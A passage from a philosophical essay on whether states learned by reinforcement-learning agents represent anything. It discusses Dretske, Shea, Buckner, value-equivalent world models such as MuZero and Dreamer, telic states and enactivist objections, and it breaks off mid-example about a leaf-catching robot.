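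One could require the system to use the relation between its states as well as the states themselves. Artiga tests for this by changing only the relation. If the cell fired 100 times faster instead of 50, but still switched on for the same sounds, the cricket would escape just as often, so it doesn't use the relation. The stricter definition still admits ordinary associative learning, though, so two connected detectors are apparently enough for a structural representation in this sense. A bee that associates yellow with nectar does well because the connection between its two internal states matches a real link between yellow flowers and nectar. If a child paints the flowers in a garden pink, the local bees learn to associate pink with nectar, and the association stops leading them to nectar when the paint comes off.

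Artiga also considers more demanding definitions. One, like Shea's, requires a component that responds to the relation between states. Others also require the system to perform a variety of mathematical operations on the states, or to be able to use them when the things they stand for are absent. The rat's map of its surroundings plausibly meets all these requirements, and it is the favourite example of people who think that structure makes something a representation. But the extra requirements could by themselves explain why the map is such a clear case of representation. They also don't reliably occur together. A body clock, for instance, is only a detector, but it can keep time for days without outside input.

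The trail of red balls supports Artiga's suspicion. The order of the balls matches the order of the streets, and the person following them would get lost if it didn't. The map's more obvious advantages are that its user can consult it before setting out and use it to reach other destinations. But Artiga doesn't deny that structural correspondence helps to explain success, and he sets aside the question of how content is determined. So structure might still determine what a state represents, even if something else makes the state a representation.

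### Dretske's recruitment account

Fred Dretske's account relies on correlation and explains how a correlated state comes to control behaviour. Butlin takes from it a test with three conditions: an internal state correlates with a feature of the environment, the system learns to produce some output when it is in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation.

A bird can learn to eat red pellets. Its visual system already enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at various things, finds the pellets palatable, and forms a connection between the visual state and pecking. From then on, the state triggers each peck. This state rather than another came to trigger pecking because it correlates with red pellets, and Dretske calls this correlation the structuring cause of the behaviour. Learning has recruited the state as an indicator of red pellets, so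 the state represents red pellets.

Dretske's third condition is meant to ensure that an animal's thoughts cause its behaviour because of what they are about. It also means that two states with the same present role in action can differ in content, if different correlations explain how they acquired that role.

Butlin argues that the image classifier AlexNet also meets the conditions. For each picture, it assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories. After each training picture, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the correct label more likely next time. Eventually some pattern of activity correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the network to give "panda" a high probability. Training preserves this effect because of the correlation.

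AlexNet pursues no goal, and its outputs don't affect which picture comes next, so Butlin also requires agency. An agent must learn in a way that is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it learns to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. The agent in the six rooms qualifies because it learns to move towards G from L or R, which earns nothing at the time but leads to a room one move from the reward.

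Someone who thinks that AlexNet's pattern represents pandas can accept all this. The argument would then show that learned content requires only a system that learns to respond selectively, which need not be an agent. Anyone who finds it implausible that AlexNet's pattern has content has a reason to reject Dretske's theory of content as well as his theory of agency, but Butlin doesn't pursue this point.

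Butlin considers a network trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement-learning agent. It behaves exactly like the agent, but Butlin denies that it is one, because it did not learn from the consequences of its outputs. A copy of the agent in the six rooms might have states just like X and Y, but on Dretske's account these could differ in content from the originals. The copy learned its moves because its states correlated with the labels in its training data, and the position of the reward affected only how those labels were produced.

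### Shea's task functions and exploitable relations

Shea thinks Dretske's recipe gives the right answer in the cases it covers, and offers a more general theory to explain why. The theory begins with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions, and that have the right sort of history. Such an outcome may have helped the system's ancestors to reproduce, been reinforced by feedback, or helped an organism to survive. Deliberate design can also give a system a task function, but Shea sets this aside because the content would then depend on the designer's thoughts.

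The feedback doesn't have to be good for the system. If a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain, pressing the lever becomes one of its task functions, even though the rat gains nothing else. A reward that an engineer picked arbitrarily can presumably give an artificial agent task functions in the same way.

Shea illustrates the rest of the theory with a robot that moves along a line and stops at a point T, where it can recharge. One internal register, r, varies with the robot's position. Another, t, has a value that changes at random until the robot happens to recharge, and then stays fixed. The robot computes

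δ = t − r

and sets the speed and direction of its wheels according to δ. It now returns to T from wherever someone puts it. We can explain this because r correlates with the robot's position, t with the position of the power source, and δ with the distance between them. Given these correlations, subtracting r from t is a sensible way of finding T. For Shea, the correlations therefore give the registers their contents. If noise disturbs r and the robot stops in the wrong place, misrepresentation explains the failure.

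A state F carries information about a condition G, in Shea's sense, if being in F changes the probability of G:

P(G | F) ≠ P(G)

The system can exploit this information if the probability changes in the same direction and for the same reason throughout some region. Otherwise a correlation that helped in the past would carry over to new cases only by luck.

A state carries far more information than it represents. If the light on the robot's workbench gets dimmer from one end to the other, r correlates with brightness as well as position. But brightness helps explain how the robot finds T only when we add that brightness correlates with position. Shea calls such a role mediated. On his account, a state represents the condition whose correlation with it plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task. One fallible way to find this condition is to ask which correlation,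 if it were more reliable, would most improve the robot's performance. Some indeterminacy remains, because t correlates equally well with "the power source is here" and "somewhere worth reaching is here", and Shea accepts that nothing in so simple a robot determines which of these t represents.

Unlike Gładziejewski, Shea allows correlation to be the basis of content. He excludes the firing pin for a different reason. It belongs to a single fixed chain of events, whereas the robot reaches the same place from many starting points and by many movements. Shea also allows structural correspondence to be the basis of content, provided that the relation between the states affects later processing or behaviour.

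Shea's theory suits neural networks better than Dretske's in two ways. Dretske's works best when a single state that already correlates with something comes to control a behaviour. Shea's also covers several states that produce behaviour together, and it allows the correlations to develop while the system learns to use them. The second feature is needed for X, because X had no state with such a correlation before training began.

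Shea is also less strict than Millikan about a network that gets its weights by chance. If the network goes on learning, and reward reinforces what it already does, it soon acquires task functions and its states acquire content.

John Krakauer objects that Shea's theory attributes representations too easily. He thinks that a system with representations must at least have a model that it can use separately from current input and behaviour, but on Shea's theory, model-free systems have representations without any such model. Shea replies that Krakauer confuses how we can tell that a system has representations with what it is to have them. Physicists need general relativity to explain a peculiarity of Mercury's orbit and can ignore it when they calculate the path of a cannonball, but the structures that the theory describes are present on Earth too. In the same way, the features that make content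 so useful for explaining a rat's planning also exist in simpler systems, even where we could explain the behaviour without mentioning content.

This doesn't make every model-free agent representational. A frog can still wipe irritants off various parts of its body after its brain is destroyed. Shea says that if it does this through mechanisms that lead straight from input to output, it achieves a robust outcome without representations. His theory requires computation over internal states, and an agent that only links each sign to a move may not do enough of it. The line between a direct link and a computation isn't always clear.

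Robert Rupert, in a critique of Shea, questions his emphasis on success. Cognitive scientists also use representations to explain why someone who has glimpsed the word "stamp" is more likely to write "lamp" when listing furniture, which is not really a success or a failure. The objection is weaker for reinforcement-learning agents, because reward measures their success. But it could apply to a state that changes how an agent behaves without changing how much reward it earns.

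### Content from future correction

Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that Dretske faces a dilemma about how closely a state must correlate with what it represents. If the correlation must be perfect during learning, so that P(F | N) = 1 for a neural state N and a feature F, then the content is fairly determinate, but N can be mistaken only after the animal leaves the environment in which it learned. This is unrealistic, because animals make mistakes while they learn, their environments are noisy, and learning can continue for decades.

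If the correlation can be weaker, N can be mistaken even during learning, but it will then correlate to some degree with many features. For example, a state that makes a bird snap at its prey may correlate with houseflies, flies in general, prey, and small dark moving specks. Each of these correlates with reward to some degree, and simple reward learning is sensitive only to that correlation.

This is the disjunction problem again in the case of X. If the lamp in A sometimes failed during training, X correlated perfectly with "L or R, or A in the dark", but only imperfectly with "two moves from the reward". Requiring perfect correlation rules out "two moves from the reward" as the content of X, and accepting imperfect correlation gives us no reason to prefer it to the disjunction.

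Buckner considers systems that predict their own sensory input, compare the prediction with what arrives, and revise their internal states to reduce the error. In his solution, the content of a state is whatever property the state is systematically likely to indicate better, in the system's environment, if this learning revises it at all. For example, Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". She couldn't yet reliably tell cats from tigers, but her representation already meant *cat*, because correction would very probably lead her to apply it to cats and not to tigers.

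Buckner argues that a system can detect an error using only its current expectations and its current input. It doesn't have to know the content in advance, and the future doesn't have to affect the present. If the system takes a plastic decoy for a duck, it expects quacking and doesn't hear any. This reveals that something is wrong, but not what the representation will eventually indicate. The revision that follows may be a bad one, but bad revisions tend to produce more errors, so only revisions that improve the predictions are likely to last.

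Buckner's main example of such a system is Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a neural network that predicts its next input. Its middle layer is too small to record every regularity. This layer is under pressure to separate situations that predict different outcomes, which Buckner calls predictive differentiation. It is also under pressure to merge situations that predict the same outcomes, since this frees capacity for other distinctions. Buckner calls this redundancy compression.

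The merging can produce new behaviour. In an experiment by Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner, ravens learned to look through a peephole to find food that an experimenter was hiding. Later, when they hid their own food near an open peephole and heard recordings of another raven, they guarded it as they did when a competitor was visibly watching, even though they could see no competitor. Buckner takes this as evidence that the ravens represented *seeing* all along, and not just the direction of another bird's gaze, because they could extend the representation to a cue they had never used in this way, but some sceptics are unconvinced.

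On Buckner's theory, animals that can't correct themselves don't have this kind of content. A frog that would go on snapping at pellets forever doesn't represent flies in Buckner's sense, though it may have simpler contents that come from evolution or basic reward learning. Here he disagrees with Shea, whose theory can assign a content that the system will never get better at detecting. Shea has argued against basing functions on the future, because too many effects would be beneficial in some circumstances and because a future benefit can't explain why a system behaves as it does now. Buckner partly avoids the first problem by tying content to a particular environment and to the most likely course of learning. He also has a different purpose, which is to predict how an animal will respond to evidence of its mistakes.

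### What X represents on each theory

If the agent without the button uses X only to select a move, the best candidate for X's content on Dretske's theory is "the reward lies towards G". This is also the content of Y, and it agrees with Millikan's theory. Even perfect correlation doesn't settle the content, because in good light X correlates perfectly with several things at once. Dretske's third condition helps more. The agent learned to move towards G because the reward lay in that direction. The letters on the doors of the two rooms didn't matter, and the distance affected the size of the estimate but not the choice of move.

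Shea's definition of information rules this content out. In every room where the agent has to choose a direction, the reward lies towards G, so being in X doesn't change the probability that it does. (If we include room S, where the agent chooses a door, X indicates only that the agent has left S.) X does carry information about distance, but this doesn't help explain how the agent reaches the reward, since an agent with a single state for all four rooms would do equally well. X carries no information about which move the agent will make, because the agent makes the same one everywhere. So X apparently represents nothing by Shea's standard.

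When the agent has a button that is worth pressing two moves from the reward but not one move away, distance does help explain its success. The content "in L or R" explains that success only if we add that those rooms are two moves from the reward, so Shea can exclude it as mediated. He would find it harder to choose between "two moves from the reward" and "walking is worth less than pressing". The second may even be the more direct explanation, because distance matters here only through its effect on value. Dretske's account also makes X about distance in this case, at least for the decision to press, since X's correlation with distance explains why the agent learned to press in X. For the decision to walk when the button is unlit, X would still mean that the reward lies towards G.

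On Buckner's theory, the answer depends on what the agent learns to predict. If it predicts only reward, it has no reason to separate L from R, but entering X in the dark room A produces an error. A network can respond by changing the estimate attached to X and also by changing when it enters X. If it has another cue to its location, such as an echo, further learning will probably teach it to enter Y in A instead. X should therefore come to indicate a distance of two moves more reliably, and this could be its content even without a button. But Buckner might not accept the example, because he intends the theory for systems that predict their sensory input and assigns a more basic kind of content to simple reward learning.

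Suppose the agent also predicts which sign it will see next. After it moves from X towards G, it sees an A if it was in L and a B if it was in R. As long as it treats the two rooms alike, it can only guess, and its errors push it to split X into two states. Buckner allows for such splits, and for states that are poised between two contents before they split. Until the split, X might therefore have no settled content, even though the agent uses it to choose moves just as it would if it made no predictions.

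Whether the agent is mistaken when the lamp in A fails depends on these differences. Without the button, X is true on the Dretskean reading, since the reward does lie towards G, and on Shea's theory it has no content that could be false. With the button lit, X is false on both theories, and its falsity explains why the agent presses the button when it shouldn't. On Buckner's theory, X can be false even without the button, provided the agent is still learning and can tell the dark room A from L and R. If engineers stop the training, X loses the kind of content that Buckner describes, because nothing will correct it any more. It keeps any content it had on the theories of Dretske and Shea, because that content depends on what the agent has already learned.

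## What training requires a learned state to capture

So far we have stipulated that training left the agent with states X and Y, one for L and R and the other for A and B. Whether a real agent ends up with states like these depends partly on its training objective, the quantity that the learning algorithm is designed to reduce or increase. Only some objectives penalise an agent for treating L and R alike. The mathematics is clearest for agents that plan with a world model, because we can work out how wrong the model can be before the agent's calculations go wrong too.

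### Value equivalence

A planner uses its model to calculate values, and the basic step is the Bellman update. It starts from a function v that assigns a number to each state, and improves on it by looking one step ahead under a policy π:

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

E averages over the actions π may choose in s and the states that may follow according to the model. If the planner keeps repeating the update, the numbers converge on the value of π in that model, whatever numbers it started with.

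Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this step to define when two models are as good as each other. Take a set of policies Π and a set of functions V. Two models are value equivalent with respect to Π and V if and only if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

where T and T̃ are the updates that the two models produce. A planner that only ever uses these policies and functions will calculate the same numbers with either model.

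Grimm and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a model by the calculations it will be used for, and that an agent with limited capacity shouldn't use that capacity to predict every detail. They tested this by restricting the model's complexity on small tasks, including a grid of four rooms and a pole balanced on a cart. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained to fit the observed transitions, especially under tighter restrictions.

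Each pair of a policy and a function gives an equation that a model must satisfy. Adding pairs can therefore rule out models but never add any, and the true model always remains. If Π and V contain every policy and every function, only the true model is left. To see why, take the function that is 1 in room L and 0 everywhere else, and the policy that always chooses the left door in S. Going through the door gives no reward, so the update gives γ times the probability that the left door leads to L. A model that gives the same number has that probability right.

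Functions like this for every room, with one policy for each action, fix all the transition probabilities. The two sets work together. If the rewards are known, m suitably independent policies and k independent functions leave a space of transition models with at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk)

dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With seven states and two actions, two policies and seven functions bring this down to zero.

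### Two doors and one goal

Suppose that the agent now collects its reward of 1 with one further action after it arrives in G, and that this ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, a room n moves from G has the value 0.9ⁿ under the best policy. That is 0.9 for A and B, 0.81 for L and R, and 0.729 for H. In S, the left door leads to L and the right door to R. A false model has the doors the other way round and is otherwise correct. The Q-value of the left door in the two models is

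true model: 0 + 0.9 × V(L) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729

false model: 0 + 0.9 × V(R) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729

and the right door also gets 0.729 in both. An agent that plans with the false model reaches G just as fast as one that plans with the true model. If engineers train a model only to get these values right, the training can't tell the two apart.

To separate the models, we need both a value function that assigns different numbers to L and R and a policy that chooses one door more often than the other. If V contains only this one value function, adding policies to Π doesn't separate the models, because the function assigns the same number to both rooms. Adding a function that assigns them different numbers isn't enough if every policy in Π chooses each door with equal probability. The expected value is then the average of the two numbers, and swapping the doors doesn't change it.

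One such policy enters by the left door and then chooses every move in the line by tossing a coin. Tossing coins has a value of about 0.583 in L but only 0.472 in R, because from R the agent can wander to H. So the value of the whole policy in S is 0.524 under the true model and 0.425 under the false one.

### What "proper" value equivalence changes

Most functions, like the one that is 1 in L and 0 elsewhere, aren't the value function of any policy, and a planner may never need them. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore compare the models after k updates instead of one, and let k go to infinity. Since repeated updates lead to the policy's value from any starting point, the set V drops out of the definition. A model is properly value equivalent to the environment, with respect to Π, if

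ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π

so that every policy in the set has the same value in the model as in the environment.

Adding policies to Π still shrinks the class, but in general no longer to a single model, even when Π contains every policy. Grimm and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in any of the remaining models is also optimal in the environment, so all of these models are good enough for planning. The same holds if Π contains only the deterministic policies, although the class can then be larger.

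Some of the freedom concerns things that don't matter. Say each room has a coloured light that changes from time to time. Under the original definition with all functions, a model must predict the light correctly, because some function is 1 when it is red and 0 when it isn't. Under the proper definition, and for policies that ignore the light, the model can have it stay green forever. (A policy that moves only on red has a value that depends on the light, so including it would rule this model out.)

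A properly equivalent model can also be wrong about things that seem to matter. Grimm and colleagues sampled one for a grid of four rooms and simulated the environment's optimal policy in the model. The simulated paths contained many diagonal moves, which are impossible in the real grid. The errors balance out, so every policy still has the right value. If the model's states represent squares of the grid, the model seems to misrepresent which squares are next to each other. On the guidance theory, this is an error only if it makes some action fail, and here it doesn't make any plan worse.

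### MuZero

MuZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without access to their rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe its three learned functions. The representation function h turns past observations into a latent state. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an imagined action, and gives a reward and the next latent state. The prediction function f takes a latent state and gives a policy p and a value v:

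s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

To choose a move, MuZero searches through possible sequences of actions in this model. To train it, the learning algorithm takes a stretch of recorded play, computes the latent state at its start, and applies g to the actions that MuZero actually took over the next five steps. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the observed one, the predicted value with the later outcome, and the predicted policy with the one that the search recommended. The loss adds up the three errors:

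loss = Σₖ ( reward error + value error + policy error ) + c‖θ‖²

The last term penalises large network weights.

MuZero's latent state is trained only to predict policies, values and rewards, and nothing in the loss compares it with the environment. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that it need not match the environment's true state or contain enough information to reconstruct the observation, and that the agent is free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make for the most accurate planning.

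In the six rooms, a MuZero agent that always moves towards G can use a single state, X, for both L and R and still predict everything perfectly, because the two rooms have the same value, best move and future reward. Both doors can then lead to X in the agent's model. This model contains no information about which door leads to which room, so it is neither the true model nor the one with the doors swapped.

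MuZero still has to distinguish X from Y, because it must predict a value of 0.81 in one and 0.9 in the other. Choosing a move doesn't require this distinction. So this objective requires a latent state to capture more than is needed to pick the next action, though everything it must capture concerns reward and action.

How much a learned state has to capture also depends on what the agent does during training. If the agent sometimes explores by moving away from G, it stays in a room worth 0.81 if it started in L, but moves to a room worth 0.729 if it started in R. An agent that uses a single state for both rooms will get at least one of these values wrong. The available actions matter too. If the agent had to choose between "east" and "west" instead of "towards G" and "away from G", the best moves in L and R would be opposite, and the policy error would separate the two rooms from the start.

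Economists have studied a similar dependence on an agent's own behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes learners that can only choose among wrong models. They fit a model to the data their own policy produces, and can settle on that model and a poor policy because the data never contradicts them.

It isn't obvious how wide a range of policies MuZero's training covers. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues compared it with four related algorithms and noted that only MuZero involved both many policies and many functions, which might explain its stronger performance. Their later derivation covers only one policy, the one the agent follows during training. It shows that reducing a simplified version of the loss also reduces a bound on the proper value equivalence error for that policy, given an assumption about how value errors are spread. Their guarantee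 of optimal planning requires equivalence for all deterministic policies, so it doesn't apply to this result. When they added a loss term for the values of earlier policies, MuZero's median score on 57 Atari games improved slightly, but this doesn't show how well a learned state serves policies further from those in training.

The objective may not even produce the right values if the model is stochastic, meaning it samples the next state at random. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that losses like MuZero's then favour models with little variation, even when these give the wrong values. For example, suppose a door leads to a room worth 1 half the time and a room worth 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. If the loss is the squared difference between a sampled outcome and the real one, the true model has an average loss of 0.5, because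 the two differ half the time. A false model in which the door always leads to a room worth 0.4 has an average loss of only 0.26. MuZero avoids this problem because its dynamics function is deterministic.

### Dreamer and the reconstruction of observations

Dreamer is a family of agents whose latent states must also capture enough information to reconstruct what the agent observes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, DreamerV3. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. Dreamer's state has two parts: h, a running memory of earlier states and actions, and z, which adds information from the current observation. The network uses both to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, and to reconstruct the observation, such as the image on the screen.

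Two further losses apply to the step from one state to the next. One trains a predictor of z that uses only the memory, before the new observation arrives, and the other makes z easier to predict. The policy and the value estimates then learn entirely from sequences of states that the model generates, and Dreamer chooses actions without a search.

A Dreamer agent's state has to contain the letter on a room's sign for the agent to reconstruct the sign, so the agent can't use the same state X for both L and R. This is true regardless of the reward or which way the agent moves. The model with swapped doors is also penalized, because it predicts an R after the left door but the observation shows an L.

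But Dreamer's objective wouldn't require the agent to learn which room is behind each door. To keep training focused on reconstruction and reward, Hafner and colleagues switch off the two losses about the next state whenever they fall below 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits. Which of two equally likely rooms lies behind a door is one bit of information, or 0.69 nats. If there were nothing else to predict, a model that gave L and R equal probability behind each door would stay under the limit, and training would not improve it. The objective would still penalize a model that confidently predicted the wrong room.

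Reconstruction also forces the state to include details that are irrelevant to reward, like the pattern on a wall. The reconstruction only has to match the observation, so if something behind a closed door never affects the agent's observations or rewards, Dreamer's losses don't require the state to carry any information about it.

Hafner and colleagues tested which of these training signals matters on 14 diverse tasks. They stopped reward and value prediction errors from shaping the latent states in one variant, and reconstruction errors from doing so in the other. Dreamer's performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal, which is unrelated to the task. The researchers contrast this with earlier algorithms, which often rely only on reward and value.

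This is good evidence that training a state to describe what the agent sees can help the agent learn to act. But the variants changed only how the states formed, and the policy still learned from reward, so we can't tell from this result how much of the information in a state the finished policy uses. Reconstruction also isn't necessary. MuZero doesn't use it, and some newer variants of Dreamer perform about as well on certain benchmarks when they train the state to predict later latent states instead.

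*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that states used for prediction and states used for control need different tests, because forecasting and deciding require a state to keep different information. When a policy improves by practising inside Dreamer's model, the latent states must have captured some structure that matters for behaviour, but their parts needn't correspond neatly to things in the world.

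### States as classes of equally good experience

MuZero and Dreamer both learn states of an environment that exists independently of their goals, even if MuZero's objective allows it to ignore most of that environment. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, propose that we define an agent's states by its goal in the first place. They begin with experiences, which are finite sequences of observations and actions:

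h = o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ

A policy makes some experiences more likely than others, so it produces a probability distribution over them. A goal g is a preference ordering of such distributions. If each of two distributions is at least as good as the other for the goal, they are equivalent, written A ∼_g B. Sorting all distributions into classes of equivalent ones gives what Amir, Niv and Langdon call telic states, from the Greek word for an end or purpose:

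S_g = Δ(H) / ∼_g

Here Δ(H) is the set of all distributions over experiences.

In an example from *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, someone is planning a walk to the park. If they only care about getting there, all the routes belong to one telic state. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes split into two telic states: those that pass a café and those that don't.

Ordinary state abstraction merges true states of the environment. In an earlier version of the proposal, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) stress that they do not start by assuming such states. For an agent whose only goal is to reach G as soon as possible, entering through L and entering through R are equally good experiences, and the question of whether it has merged two states that are really different does not arise.

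Amir and colleagues tried out the idea on data from rats that smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. The wells differed in how much liquid they gave and how soon. The researchers assumed that each rat's goal was a weighted mix of preferences for larger amounts, shorter delays and the right-hand side, and found the weights that best fitted its choices. The weights on amount and delay were larger than those fitted to simulated rats that chose at random. In one rat, reaction times also correlated with the telic state that this method assigned, but weren't consistently related to how many trials the rat had done.

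The method evidently finds sensible preferences in behaviour. Its results are much weaker evidence about how rats group their experiences internally, because the researchers chose the three features in advance and inferred the states from the rats' choices.

Telic states can also be too coarse to act on. If the agent in the six rooms has to choose between "east" and "west", it needs opposite moves in L and R, even though the two routes are equally good and belong to the same class. Amir and colleagues suggest that an agent could estimate its current telic state from its history and use that estimate to choose an action. They accept that this discards information, which may include things that affect what happens next.

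The proposal also doesn't remove the need for information about the environment. An agent can't rank policies by the experiences they lead to unless it can tell which experiences those are. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* assumes that the agent has a model for this and sets aside how it acquires one. In the 2023 version, Amir and colleagues concede that their approach, in a sense, shifts what needs explaining from states to observations and actions, though they think that goals may explain those too. As it stands, the account identifies which distinctions a goal makes important, but the model it assumes may contain many others.

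### What the objective leaves open

An agent may keep L and R separate even when its objective allows it to merge them. The signs in the two rooms look different, so the network starts with different inputs and may preserve the difference. MuZero's loss doesn't directly penalize it for doing so. Two MuZero agents could therefore have the same loss and make the same moves while one used X for both rooms and the other used a separate state for each. The outcome will depend on the network's design, its initial weights and the order of its experience.

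A learned model can be better than its objective seems to require. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared a trained MuZero with AlphaZero, an earlier system that searches with the exact rules. MuZero played as well as AlphaZero even when both searched for up to ten seconds, though its training had used searches of about a tenth of a second. Its model evidently stayed reliable in searches much longer than those used in training. In Atari games, by contrast, extra search soon stopped helping, perhaps because the model was less accurate. We can't tell from either result what the latent states contain, since many different models can support equally good play.

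To find that out, researchers have to examine the states themselves. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) gives a strict standard for this. A model is faithful if, once the agent has made enough observations, it meets two conditions:

- the latent state that the model predicts after an action is the same one that the agent computes when it has really taken the action;
- whenever two situations produce the same latent state, the environment is in the same state in both.

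X fails the second condition because it occurs in both L and R. The paper shows how models can fall short of the standard in a simulated task of swinging a pole upright on a cart. It recommends looking at reward together with latent prediction and how well one can decode the environment's state from the latent state. High reward alone would not reveal a failure like that of X.

The first condition also bears on what an imagined state represents. Suppose a MuZero agent has separate states for when it is in L and when it is in R. In S, it imagines going through the left door, and its model produces a latent state with a value of 0.81. Does this state represent L or R? If it is the same state the agent enters in R, we have a reason to say that the model has the doors the wrong way round. But MuZero's loss doesn't require imagined states to match the ones that observations produce, so the imagined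 state may match neither. As long as the agent always moves towards G, the state's role in planning doesn't favour L or R either. The state could still represent L on an account where content depends on how the state arises, because in training it follows the left door, which leads to L.

Dreamer raises a different difficulty, because its objective requires the state to carry information about the letter on the sign even if the policy ignores the letter and responds only to the distance from G. In that case, the guidance theory gives no reason to say that the state represents the letter, unless the agent uses the letter in some other way. On a theory like Millikan's, the part of the network that reconstructs the image could count as a consumer, since training shaped it to produce the right letter and it can do so only if the state varies with the sign. The state would then represent the letter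 for that consumer, even though Dreamer doesn't need the reconstruction to act.

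## Whether forward models and value estimates are about the world at all

The theories so far disagree about what a state like X represents, but each allows at least some learned states to represent something in the agent's surroundings. Radical enactivists, by contrast, hold that skilled action doesn't need content at all. Rusanen and colleagues think that reinforcement-learning agents do have representations, but of parts of the algorithm's formal environment rather than of things in the physical world.

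### Grasping a leaf without representing it

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin's book *Radicalizing enactivism* defends the view that basic minds have no content. On this view, only minds that culture has shaped, above all through public language, have thoughts that can be true or false. Myin and Hutto (2015), in *REC*, use the example of someone who chases and grasps a swirling leaf. The act is directed at the leaf, but nothing in the person has to represent it.

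Hutto and Myin's main argument is the Hard Problem of Content. Anyone who attributes content to a physical state must explain how the state comes to be true or false, and they think that no existing theory does so. Roberts (2013) reviews the argument in *Radicalizing Enactivism*. From a reliable correlation, we can learn when a state will occur, but not what it means. For theories that rely on the consumer, the problem is different. Biology may determine that a frog's state is directed at a fly, but Hutto and Myin doubt that it can settle how the state represents the fly. The guidance theory had the same problem. They conclude that we should continue to say that such states are directed at things, but stop attributing content to them.

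Hutto and Myin could accept that training a reinforcement-learning agent can produce a state that correlates with the leaf's position, and that this state can steer a robot's hand because of the correlation. They need only deny that the state is true or false.

Roberts finds their criticism of other theories largely compelling, but thinks their own view makes it hard to distinguish correct perception from illusion, since it gives neither correctness conditions. He also points out that they allow content in minds with language, but don't hold their own account of that content to the standard they apply to other theories. The problem with illusion matters more here because robots sometimes miss the leaf, and we want to explain why.

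### What job a forward model does

Ramsey's job description challenge asks what a state does in a system *as a representation*, and X has no very good answer, since all it does in the original six rooms is switch on a move. A forward model, which is a world model that the agent uses for prediction, is a better candidate. An agent that looks one step ahead chooses

aₜ = argmaxₐ Σ P(s′ | sₜ, a, M′) V(s′)

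where M′ is the forward model, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and the sum runs over the possible next states. To apply this rule, the agent has to consult the model about every action it might take, including those it then rejects. The model takes the place of trying the action out.

Pain and Mann mention two more features of the map, Gładziejewski's favourite example. A map can guide its users in a detachable way, and it lets them detect errors. A forward model has both features, because the agent can run it without moving and can compare its prediction with the next observation. The model therefore seems to have a real function as a stand-in, but this leaves open what it stands in for, or whether such a stand-in needs truth conditions at all.

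Rusanen and colleagues answer the enactivists by appealing to the demands of action. They allow that a fly might manage without representations, because it is small, has little inertia and has few actions to choose from. But a person grasping a moving leaf has to combine vision, touch and the sense of where the limbs are, and coordinate eyes, arm and posture. The leaf may also move in ways that make old habits useless, so the person has to estimate how untried movements would turn out.

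This is a good reason to think that people predict, but a weaker reason to think that their predictions have content, since an enactivist could accept the predictive mechanism and describe it as a reactivation of earlier dealings with leaves. Rusanen and colleagues reply, in effect, that the enactivists have the wrong kind of representation in mind. Hutto and Myin model representations on percepts, which describe how things are and depend on sensory contact with them. Value estimates and forward models are goal-directed representations, which stand for the expected outcomes of actions and are tested against reward.

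### An environment made of formal states

"Environment" is a technical term in reinforcement learning. Rusanen and colleagues take it to mean a "synthetic environment", the state space that the algorithm's designers specify. A forward model represents the predicted states of this synthetic environment, given the agent's policy, rather than real hands or the paths of real leaves.

They argue, in part, that a forward model represents "possible worlds" instead of real environments because the states it predicts lie in the future, so it has no existing target. This doesn't seem to follow. A forecast of rain for tomorrow also has no existing target, but it is about the weather in a real place and will turn out right or wrong. Many of the agent's predictions concern actions it never takes, so nothing ever confirms or refutes them. Even so, "if the hand moved left now, it would touch the leaf" can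 be a claim about the actual hand and leaf.

Rusanen and colleagues also accept Nelson Goodman's condition that representation is intransitive. They therefore argue that even if the forward model stands for the synthetic environment, and the synthetic environment stands for the physical one, it doesn't follow that the forward model stands for the physical environment. Everyday examples support them, such as a library's catalogue number, which stands for a novel about whales but not for whales.

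A photocopy of a street map, by contrast, reproduces the map, and a visitor can also use it to find a street. So the chain doesn't establish whether a forward model is about the leaf. If it is, there must be some further reason, such as how the agent uses the model or why the model works.

Rusanen and colleagues accept that success in the physical world often requires a "sufficient correspondence" between the two environments. A robot hand that picks up leaves has to take account of a leaf's location, size and distance. But they add that engineers can achieve this correspondence in several ways, not all of which involve representation. Feedback from the world may just cause the algorithm to adjust its parameters, and, like Ramsey, they don't count a mere causal link as representation.

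### Whether the model can be wrong about the leaf

Imagine a robot that catches leaves drifting along a rail. A camera gives the leaf's position in centimetres, and this reading is the state that the learning algorithm receives. The forward model predicts the reading at the moment when the hand will close, and the hand closes at the predicted position. Once the robot has learned to do this well, somebody knocks the camera, so that every later reading is 5 cm too low. It makes a difference when this happens:

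- If it happens before the reach, the model predicts 30 and the next reading is 30, but the leaf is at 35. The hand closes at 30 and misses.
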